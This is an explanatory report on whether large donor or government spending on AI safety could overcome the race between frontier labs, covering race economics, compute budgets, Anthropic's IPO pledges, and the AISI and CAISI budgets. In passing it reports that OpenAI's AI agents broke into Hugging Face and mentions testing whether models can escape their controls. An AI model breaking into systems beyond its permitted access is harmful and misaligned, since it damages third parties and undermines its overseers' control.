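# Could large government or philanthropic spending on AI safety overcome competition between AI labs?

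## The claim and what would have to be true

AI safety spending is the money or computing power that governments, charities and AI companies use to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. These harms include accidents, misuse (such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network) and a loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Some people think a very large sum could make AI development safe even while AI companies race one another. Others think the race would cancel the effect of the money or end the spending.

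The competing labs are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. These labs do capability research, which makes the models more able, and safety research, which makes them less dangerous, for example by testing them for harmful skills before release. Both kinds of research need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and a chip used for one can't be used for the other at the same time.

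### Two labs and a delayed release

Suppose labs A and B both finish a new model in March, and each suspects that its model could help an amateur attack computer networks. Three months of testing would show whether it could and let the lab fix most of the problems it found. If both labs test, both release in June and neither falls behind. If only A tests, B has the market to itself for three months, signs up A's customers and has more revenue for its next model. A's managers expect this, so they are tempted to release in March. B's managers can see that A is tempted, which gives them another reason to release in March, even though both labs would prefer that they both test and release in June.

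Competitive pressure is this incentive to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival may otherwise take the lead. Testing imposes a safety tax on A, which is the extra money, time or performance a developer gives up to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Most of the tax here is time. Suppose a donor offers to pay A's testers. The offer may change nothing, because their salaries were not the main problem. But if the money lets A hire three times as many testers and finish in one month, the tax falls, and A may well accept the shorter delay. Much of the dispute over large sums is about how far money can reduce the safety tax.

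The example simplifies an argument from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI. A company spends money on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. A race raises the return on speed, so companies stop at a lower level of safety spending. When one company cuts safety to go faster, it improves its own expected position in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. This is a collective action problem because all the companies would do better if none of them cut safety, but each expects to do better by cutting it.

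All of this assumes that coming first is worth more than coming second, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. A company that enters late can copy the leader's research, and it knows more about what customers and regulators want. Askell and colleagues present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also treat profit as a company's only motive, though they do not believe this is true.

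Anthropic seems to think that its place in the race matters. It has filed an S-1, the prospectus that a company submits to US regulators before it sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve AI. This is weak evidence of how Anthropic's managers would respond to an outside grant, because it is one commentator's reading of a document written for investors, who like to hear that a company expects to win.

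### Lower risk or a slower race

People who argue over whether spending on AI safety works often have different results in mind. One is that labs move as fast as before, but each new model is less likely to cause a disaster. The other is that the race slows down.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) measures danger as a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about an 11 percent risk over a year. If safety research halves the hazard, the risk for the year falls to about 6 percent without anyone slowing down. If the labs instead take two years to make the same progress and nothing else changes, the hazard stays at 1 percent a month and the total risk rises to about 21 percent.

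So delay helps if researchers use the extra months to learn how to make the next model safer, but it is not safe in itself. Gan adds another source of danger, which comes with each step up in capability rather than with each month that passes. Delay helps with this danger, too, only through what safety researchers learn in the meantime. In Gan's calibration, without any safety learning, labs would have no reason to slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule that limited development at every lab at once.

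On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. On Gan's analysis, the audits can lower risk by raising safety effort, but they do not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the accord is a success, depending on whether they want safer models or more time.

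The hopeful claim is mainly that spending on AI safety would lower the risk at a given speed of development. Spending could therefore help even if the labs kept racing. Continued racing becomes an objection if the labs respond to safer models by speeding up enough to cancel the reduction in risk.

### What the money could pay for

Safety research is the most obvious thing to fund. A foundation or government pays for researchers, test facilities and compute, inside or outside the labs, and hopes the labs adopt what the researchers find.

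A funder could instead back one developer it trusts, so that this developer gets far enough ahead that it can be cautious. If a government does this, with money, contracts, compute or protection, the company becomes a national champion. The economics of research races gives the idea some support. Askell and colleagues note that the further the leader is ahead of the runner-up, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. But if the trusted developer starts out behind, the money narrows the gap and increases the pressure to make that trade.

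Or the funder could pay for rules and for the people who enforce them. Drug companies, like AI labs, gain by getting to market early, but they do not generally compete by skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have set a minimum level of safety in older industries. The blog The Counterfactual argues that research cannot absorb billions and that, without legislation, every technical advance in safety is "effectively optional" for the labs. It recommends spending the first billions on mass media, campaigning and lobbying. "Optional" is a little strong, because a company can earn money by being safe where customers can tell a safer product from a more dangerous one. But Askell and colleagues doubt that customers of AI companies usually can.

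Some donors already fund enforcement, but in small amounts. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants totaling a little over $1 million. The largest, $500,000, went to a team at the research group FAR.AI that tests whether models manipulate people. The European Union's AI Office has a mandate to enforce standards on manipulation but lacks the capacity to do it alone.

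### A fund of $50 billion a year

The example used here is a hypothetical fund that pays out $50 billion a year for ten years, with money from governments, donors or both. The $500 billion total would be nearly three times the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose stake in OpenAI is worth about $180 billion, according to The Counterfactual.

The usual comparison is with what the largest technology companies spend on data centres, chips and other lasting equipment. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the plans of four of them for the 2026 calendar year:

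| Company | Plan in January (billion dollars) | Plan in October (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The top of the range was slightly higher in July, before late deliveries of capacity led Microsoft to cut its plan by $5 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gets as much as $828 billion by adding SpaceX, which now includes the lab xAI. The fund equals about 7 percent of a year's capital spending by the four companies alone. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, which means they spend as much as the fund's annual budget roughly every three weeks.

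That comparison makes $50 billion look misleadingly small, because most of those data centres do not serve capability research. Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to other businesses, Alphabet needs it for search and YouTube, and Meta uses AI to rank posts and target advertisements, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief told analysts customer demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

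Equipment also lasts for years, while a researcher's annual salary buys one year of work. About 65 percent of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went into servers and networking gear with useful lives of around six years, and the rest went into data centres that last between seven and 40 years. However, the four-company total leaves out data centres that other companies build for the labs. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI, expects to invest $90 to 95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year.

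The labs' compute bills are a closer comparison. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The hypothetical fund would match that amount, which covers serving customers as well as research. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's spending on research compute alone at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

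According to its prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. The fund would have paid out $25 billion in the same six months, over four times as much. The $5.93 billion includes safety research as well as capability research, so it also overstates what the lab spends on making models more capable.

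The comparison will become less favorable as lab spending grows. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's bill for training models at $4.1 billion in all of 2025, less than it spent on research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver. A fund fixed at $50 billion a year could start at several times one lab's research budget but eventually equal about half of one lab's compute bill.

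### The two arguments, premise by premise

The hopeful argument, with research as the use of the money, goes like this:

1. The money is committed, and it lasts. Governments and donors keep paying through elections, recessions and falls in share prices.
2. The field can turn the money into useful work. Its absorptive capacity, the amount it can spend in a year before extra money buys little more, is large or can grow quickly.
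3. Labs do not convert the gain into speed. They neither race harder because their models have become safer nor cut their own safety budgets because somebody else is paying, which economists call crowding out.
4. The leaders of the labs are willing to adopt what the researchers find, including when it costs them time.
5. Foreign rivals do not undo the gain by building equally capable systems without the safeguards.

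Therefore a large enough sum makes AI development safe even while labs race.

A sceptic can answer point by point:

1. The money does not last. Much of the private money is AI stock, and governments withdraw support once safety seems to cost their own companies the lead.
2. The field has too few people and too few good projects, so most of a very large sum buys little.
3. Labs do convert the gain into speed. Part of the danger that a lab's speed creates falls on others (the hazard externality), while the lab keeps the better odds in the contest for market leadership. Once its models are safer, going faster pays.
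4. Leaders who would rather be careful cannot act on it for long, because investors, staff and customers move to a faster rival.
5. A foreign lab or government has no reason to hold back, and fear of it speeds up the labs at home.

Therefore competition cancels the effect of the money, or ends the spending.

The hopeful conclusion requires all five premises to hold, but most of them can hold in part. If labs give back a third of a safety gain by speeding up, two thirds of it remains. If half the money is wasted, the other half may still pay for something important. To justify the word "cancels", the sceptic has to show that the losses are nearly total, at one point or in combination. Multiplying probabilities makes the sceptic's job look easier, since five independent premises that are each 80 percent likely all hold only about a third of the time. But that calculation treats each premise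 as simply true or false, and the premises are not independent. For example, a leader who is keen to adopt safety research is also less likely to cut the budget for it.

The list changes if the money goes elsewhere. If a funder backs a single developer, that developer must gain a wide lead and then use it to be cautious. If a funder pays for rules, the willingness of the labs' leaders matters much less, since a common rule binds them regardless. But legislators must pass the rule, and inspectors must be able to tell when a lab breaks it. Foreign rivals remain a difficulty in both cases.

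## Philanthropic money: how much is pledged and how firm it is

Charities and private donors already pay for AI safety work, but they give far less than a $50 billion fund would. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) together gave about $570 million in 2025 and should give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information. The totals also count some money twice, because one funder often gives through another.

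| Funder | 2025 (million dollars) | 2026, expected (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 (all catastrophic risks) |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, so its totals may include money for other causes. The $409 million for 2025 combines $324 million from a fund devoted to AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophes in general. Coefficient itself says it committed $351 million that year to technical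 AI safety, security and training people for the field. The $1 billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks of every kind, and Coefficient has not published the AI portion.

Two of its recent grants are very large for this field. One, of up to $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. The other went to Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Manifund puts the Redwood grant at more than $70 million over two years, while *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts it at $36 million. The two figures would be consistent if $36 million covered one year.

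The OpenAI Foundation is the wealthiest funder but has so far given little to AI safety. In June 2026 it said it was finalizing over $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". That category includes defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effect on young people, so only some of the money is for AI safety as this report defines it. As of November 1, the foundation had not published a list of the grants. Manifund expects it to give away $250 million this year, which would be about 0.14 percent of its $180 billion stake in OpenAI.

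Current giving depends heavily on one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants and also gives through Lightcone Commons, a smaller funder. Together with Coefficient's $1 billion, the couple's money makes up more than half of the 2026 total. Their foundation, Good Ventures, which holds their charitable wealth, had about $10 billion at last count, according to Observer. It could keep giving $1 billion a year for catastrophic risks for some time, but it could not give $10 billion a year for long.

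### What Anthropic's flotation added

Much larger sums may come from Anthropic, which sold shares to the public for the first time on November 18, 2026. At $83 a share, it was worth about $1.5 trillion. The company, its employees and its founders have each promised some of their stock to charity, on very different terms.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports from the S-1 that Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $74 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company each time its value rises 50 percent above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

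This is the firmest of the large promises, because the shares have already been transferred. But Anthropic wholly owns the company that now holds them and has announced no timetable for paying anything out. It says it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how easily a later board could slow the giving or change its purpose.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a program that matches the shares they pledge to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion at $95 a share.

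The founders' pledge is the largest and the least firm. The seven co-founders hold roughly 1.69 billion shares (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and each has pledged 80 percent of their holding. At $87.64 a share, that comes to about $118 billion. In the S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and says they are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when, how much, or to whom they will give. Still, disclosing the pledges in a prospectus probably makes them harder to drop quietly.

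The headline totals for these promises are hard to combine because they use different prices. TechCrunch's widely repeated figure of $156 billion uses a price of $95 and leaves out the founders, while the Associated Press's figure of $112 billion for the founders uses $83. Anthropic says roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. That percentage already includes the fund, the employee program and the founders' pledge.

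### From shares to safety grants

Most forecasts of charitable giving from AI wealth cover all causes together. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that AI wealth would create about $370 billion in charitable assets and $37 billion to $100 billion a year in giving. Her range assumes that donors pay out between 10 and 27 percent of the assets each year. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion a year, near the bottom of that range. Stan notes that Berger's projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned listings. Even if Berger is right, the new giving to all causes combined would be smaller than the hypothetical safety fund.

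The founders' pledge is a useful example for estimating how much of the money might reach AI safety, because it is the largest single amount and each step of the estimate uses an assumption that readers can change.

The $118 billion assumes that the founders give everything they pledged and that the share price holds while they sell. The price might not hold. Anthropic's public offering was 980 million shares, and the founders have pledged about 1.35 billion. All the Anthropic stock promised to charity, including the fund and the employee program, comes to about three billion shares, three times the size of the offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports a warning in the prospectus that sales by insiders, or the expectation of them, could push the price down. Donors would have to sell slowly, or give the shares to charities that sell slowly.

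They also have to wait to sell. The founders' lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after the IPO, lasts up to 365 days, with some shares free after about 180. Employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the date and price of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. Little of this money will reach any charity before the spring of 2027, and most of the founders' share will arrive later.

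Then donors have to pay the money out, and rich donors are often slow to do so. Nvidia head Jensen Huang's foundation held $9.1 billion at the end of 2024 and made $126 million in grants that year, about 1.4 percent of its holdings. According to Observer, roughly two thirds of that grant money went to a donor-advised fund, an account that a donor puts money into now and makes grants from later. These accounts don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year, and Anthropic's employees have access to them too.

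Donors may give faster this time. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but that the perils and promise of AI should make this group feel more urgency. Adam Nash also expects them to give quickly, though he has a commercial interest in saying so because his company, Daffy, provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff. Coefficient's budget for catastrophic risks this year equals about a tenth of Good Ventures' assets, which is better evidence that a large donor can move fast.

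AI safety is one of many causes the donors could choose. If the founders gave away 10 percent of their $118 billion each year, and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $2.4 billion a year. At the Huang foundation's rate of 1.4 percent, with the same one-fifth share, it would receive about $330 million. The one-fifth share is an illustration, because the founders have not announced how they will divide the money among causes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay and linked it to concern about the concentration of wealth rather than unsafe models.

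Anthropic's own charitable plans also include causes other than AI safety. Before it announced the Public Benefit Fund, the company committed $200 million to study and address AI's effect on jobs, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). It cited the same problem as one where the fund might take "bolder approaches", and it also suggested large gifts to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Separately, it has promised $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits and $50 million for charities around San Francisco, where early recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy program. All of this may be worthwhile, but none of it makes an AI model less likely to cause a catastrophe. Adding the whole $74 billion fund to a total for AI safety would therefore include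 money that may go to laid-off workers.

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, carries out the same exercise for the field as a whole, with a model built in July, before the flotation. In its central scenario, yearly funding for AI safety, strictly defined, jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays about level until 2035. The money has only two sources:

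| Source | Assets in the model (billion dollars) | Yearly AI safety funding (billion dollars) | Share of assets reaching AI safety each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 78.3 | 3.68 | 4.7% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 221.5 | 3.17 | 1.4% |

The result depends on the percentages in the last column, and both look high. If the founders paid out 10 percent of their assets a year, nearly half of their giving would have to go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation would have to spend almost 13 times what Manifund expects from it in 2026, on a narrower set of projects. Both are possible, but neither the founders nor the foundation has announced plans to spend on that scale.

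Other parts of the model now look low. In Chuzeville's model, the field receives less in 2027 than Manifund expects in 2026, partly because the model starts from a 2025 total of $0.22 billion, less than half of Manifund's. The founders' shares have also risen in value by about half since July's estimate, which would raise the founders' yearly contribution from $3.68 billion to about $5.6 billion if the other assumptions stayed the same. Chuzeville calls the model a scenario rather than a forecast and doubts that the field could use such sums at first, estimating that there would be enough good people and projects for only $0.92 billion of the 2028 money.

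It therefore seems plausible that donors will give a few billion dollars a year by the end of the decade, but not $50 billion. At $87.64 a share, everything promised by Anthropic, its employees and its founders comes to about $263 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's stake brings the total to about $443 billion. The hypothetical fund would pay out $500 billion over ten years, so these donors could not cover it even if they gave nothing to global health, poverty or any other cause. Unless AI shares rise enough to change that, most of the $50 billion a year would have to come from governments.

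### If AI shares fall

Nearly all of the new money is stock in two companies, so its value depends on their share prices. Anthropic's share price swung by more than $30 in its first three days of trading. The table below shows what the pledges are worth at share prices of $87.64, the close on November 23, and $58.76, the price implied by the last private funding round before the IPO. The employee figures come from TechCrunch's estimates.

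| Promise | Shares (millions) | At $87.64 (billion dollars) | At $58.76 (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 74 | 50 |
| Employees' pledges | about 242 | 21 | 14 |
| Company match | about 558 | 49 | 33 |
| Founders' 80 percent | about 1,350 | 118 | 79 |

Investors were trading at the lower price only months ago. If the price fell back to that level, every line would shrink by a third, for a total loss of nearly $48 billion, excluding the founders. That is about 26 times what all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. A charity that gives away a fixed percentage of its assets would cut its grants by a third. One that had promised fixed sums could keep paying them for a while, but it would have to sell more shares to do so.

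Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", with Redwood's grant as the main example. The argument is more convincing as a prediction than as a description of 2026. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and Coefficient could fund Redwood before Anthropic had a public share price. But if Chuzeville is roughly right about 2028, most of the field's budget will depend on the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI by then.

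The standard remedy is to diversify by selling the AI shares as each lock-up ends and buying assets that don't depend on AI. This would have helped a lot on November 23, when the Nasdaq index rose about 6 percent while Anthropic fell 1.4 percent. It would have helped much less a few days earlier, when, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, a fall in AI shares spread to the main American index and to markets in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. To protect themselves against a fall like that, donors would need bonds or other assets far removed from technology. The founders can't sell most of their stock until late 2027, and if they then sold quickly, other investors might think they had lost confidence.

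Charities can also diversify their donors. Many groups close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where donations do the most good, learned to do this after losing Sam Bankman-Fried, a major backer who went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists now avoid relying too heavily on any one funder. But having several donors helps AI safety groups less if those donors all hold Anthropic shares.

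The field might need less money in a crash, but only if AI shares fell because AI had stopped improving. Dangerous models would then be further away, and a smaller budget might be enough. Shares also fall because interest rates rise, a cheaper rival takes customers, or insiders want to sell. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent on its second day of trading amid fears of insider selling, with no change in what its models could do.

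In a fall like that, the donors would lose money immediately, while the labs could carry on. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and the flotation has since raised about $80 billion more. But Anthropic couldn't ignore a slump that lasted many years, because it has commitments to buy computing power that thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion, and thezvi expects it to need still more. The worst case for safety donors is probably a moderate fall lasting a year or two, long enough to force grant cuts but too short to slow the labs much.

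### Donors with a stake in the labs

Many of the new donors own part of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to examine. Suppose a research group asks the Public Benefit Fund for $10 million to test whether Anthropic's next model can escape its controls. If the group finds a serious problem, Anthropic might delay the release, and its shares might fall 5 percent. The fund would lose about $3.7 billion, or 370 times the grant. Even if nobody orders them to reject the proposal, the people who choose the grants may prefer projects that are less likely to threaten the fund's investment.

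Shareholders also have a reason to want safe models, since a disaster could destroy their company. So a donor with Anthropic stock may be willing to pay for research that helps Anthropic avoid accidents, or for scrutiny of its rivals. The conflict of interest is greater for work that might slow Anthropic down, such as publishing embarrassing test results or pressing for strict rules. Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

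Even if the founders honoured the pledge in full, they would keep a financial interest in the company, because the 20 percent they have not promised is worth about $30 billion. They also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and Sataua points out that a founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and still help decide how to cast those votes. According to thezvi, employees who pledge stock receive special shares with votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged. The Public Benefit Fund's own shares carry no votes, so the fund could not use them to push Anthropic towards caution.

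The overlap is more direct at the OpenAI Foundation. Its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, runs its AI resilience team. His background gives the team unusual knowledge of how a lab works, but the foundation's ties to OpenAI make it an unlikely source of money for the company's harshest critics.

Coefficient has tried to separate its giving from its donors' investments. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. The nonprofit still benefits when Anthropic does well, and because they have not named it, outsiders can't see who runs it or what it funds.

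Coefficient goes further with its newer investments. When it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it and Good Ventures by default donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Manifund reports that Coefficient does this to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies they affect. Because any gains go to malaria prevention, Coefficient's staff have no budget of their own to protect when they fund a company's critics.

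The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety work in Asia and Europe, avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It draws on more than a dozen donors and hopes to reach about $100 million in 2026, about a twentieth of this year's total for the field. If $6.84 billion arrived in 2028, as in Chuzeville's scenario, and Astralis stayed the same size, its money would equal less than 2 percent of that sum.

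## Government money: programmes so far and whether they would last

A government could afford the $50 billion a year that donors can't, but the public bodies that work on AI safety today are small. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, a news site that Coefficient Giving funds, puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million this year and AISI's at almost six times that. Their combined budget is roughly $100 million, less than a third of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

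### What the public institutes pay for

AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests the most powerful models before release, studies what they can do and develops ways to reduce the risks. In a research budget published in October 2025, DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The department said this was enough to maintain current operations, though inflation would reduce what a flat £60 million can buy.

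A year later the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the number of years this covers. If AISI spends the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, its yearly budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

The £120 million was part of a package of more than £415 million for "AI security", according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by techUK, the British technology industry's trade body. Most of the rest goes to defences against what criminals or hostile states might do with AI, including £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". These defences may save lives, but they don't make AI models themselves safer. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) separately lists a £40 million unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, which is closer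 to AI safety.

AISI also funds researchers elsewhere through the Alignment Project, which supports work on getting advanced AI systems to act as intended. By February 2026 the project had £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of around £450,000 each, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Researchers get grants, access to compute and mentoring from AISI's scientists. Taxpayers provide only part of the support, as the backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, along with charities and public bodies from Canada and Australia. Even with all these backers, the project's funding is less than a quarter of Coefficient's largest recent grant.

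CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It tests American labs' models under voluntary agreements, evaluates foreign models and helps write security guidelines. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. Half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund brings CAISI's total to $15 million.

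Several proposals would increase CAISI's budget:

| Proposal | CAISI's yearly budget (million dollars) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | 10 | In force |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | 20 | Approved by the House science committee in June 2026 |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 28 | Before Congress |
| Great American AI Act | 100, for three years | Discussion draft, not introduced as of July 2026 |

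The two acts would only authorize the money, so Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending bill. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the first act, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources say he withdrew it because a procedural rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million.

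Unlike both institutes, the EU's AI Office can compel labs to comply. Founders Pledge describes it as the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI. Those powers took effect on August 2, 2026. But the office also has a small team and relies on donor-funded outside groups. Founders Pledge gave one of them, Apart Research, $200,000 for a six-month project that included producing measurements the office needed before it could use its new powers.

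None of these programmes comes close to $1 billion a year. Even the largest proposal for CAISI would total $300 million over three years, which is 0.6 percent of what the hypothetical fund would pay out in a single year.

### The case for public money

Governments already spend sums of this size on other things, including AI. The Trump administration's defence request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The request is one-time and Congress has not approved it, but it is nearly as large as the hypothetical fund's $50 billion a year. That $50 billion would be less than 5 percent of the Senate's defence bill for the year, which comes to almost $1.1 trillion. On a smaller scale, Britain's main research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according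 to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. AISI was due to receive £240 million over the same period before Healey's increase.

Public money also avoids some of the weaknesses of the donors' money. Tax revenue falls when share prices fall, but a government can borrow to cover the gap. A civil servant can approve a study critical of Anthropic without lowering the value of the assets that fund the department. And governments can pay for work that won't yield results for decades, which few private donors have done on this scale.

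Congress could pay for a fund of this size if enough members supported it. It is less certain that they would, or that their successors would keep supporting it for ten years.

### Annual budgets

The US Congress decides most research budgets one year at a time, and often late. It had passed none of its regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when the year began on October 1, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, but such laws usually keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level. CAISI therefore has to wait for its increase, even though the White House and members of both parties support one. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.1 billion for NIST, but its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, doesn't give a figure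 for CAISI.

A few months' delay matters more to a testing team than to most agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI struggles to hire because the people it needs can earn much more at private companies. An expert choosing between a lab and a government job may not wait to see whether Congress funds the government job.

However, annual budgets also let Congress protect a programme that the president wants to cut. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked for a 57 percent cut to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's university research. Congress cut it by about 3 percent, from $9.1 billion to $8.8 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. Legislators are probably more willing to protect an old agency that sends grants to universities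 across the country than a new one with a small staff in Washington.

Britain plans its spending further ahead, so AISI has yearly funding figures up to 2030. But DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money away from programmes that perform poorly.

### New governments and new names

Both institutes have already been through a change of governing party and a change of name. The British institute started under a Conservative government in 2023, and Labour replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025. The American one started as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it its present name in June 2025.

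Safety work continued under the new names. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. People familiar with the centre told Transformer that it still tests frontier models as it did under Biden. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. The British government announced the £27 million for alignment research a year after it dropped "Safety" from its institute's name.

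The American government has interfered more with CAISI's leadership and results than with its budget. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head of CAISI. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The government could treat a hypothetical $50 billion-a-year fund the same way, leaving its budget intact but stopping it from publishing its most important findings.

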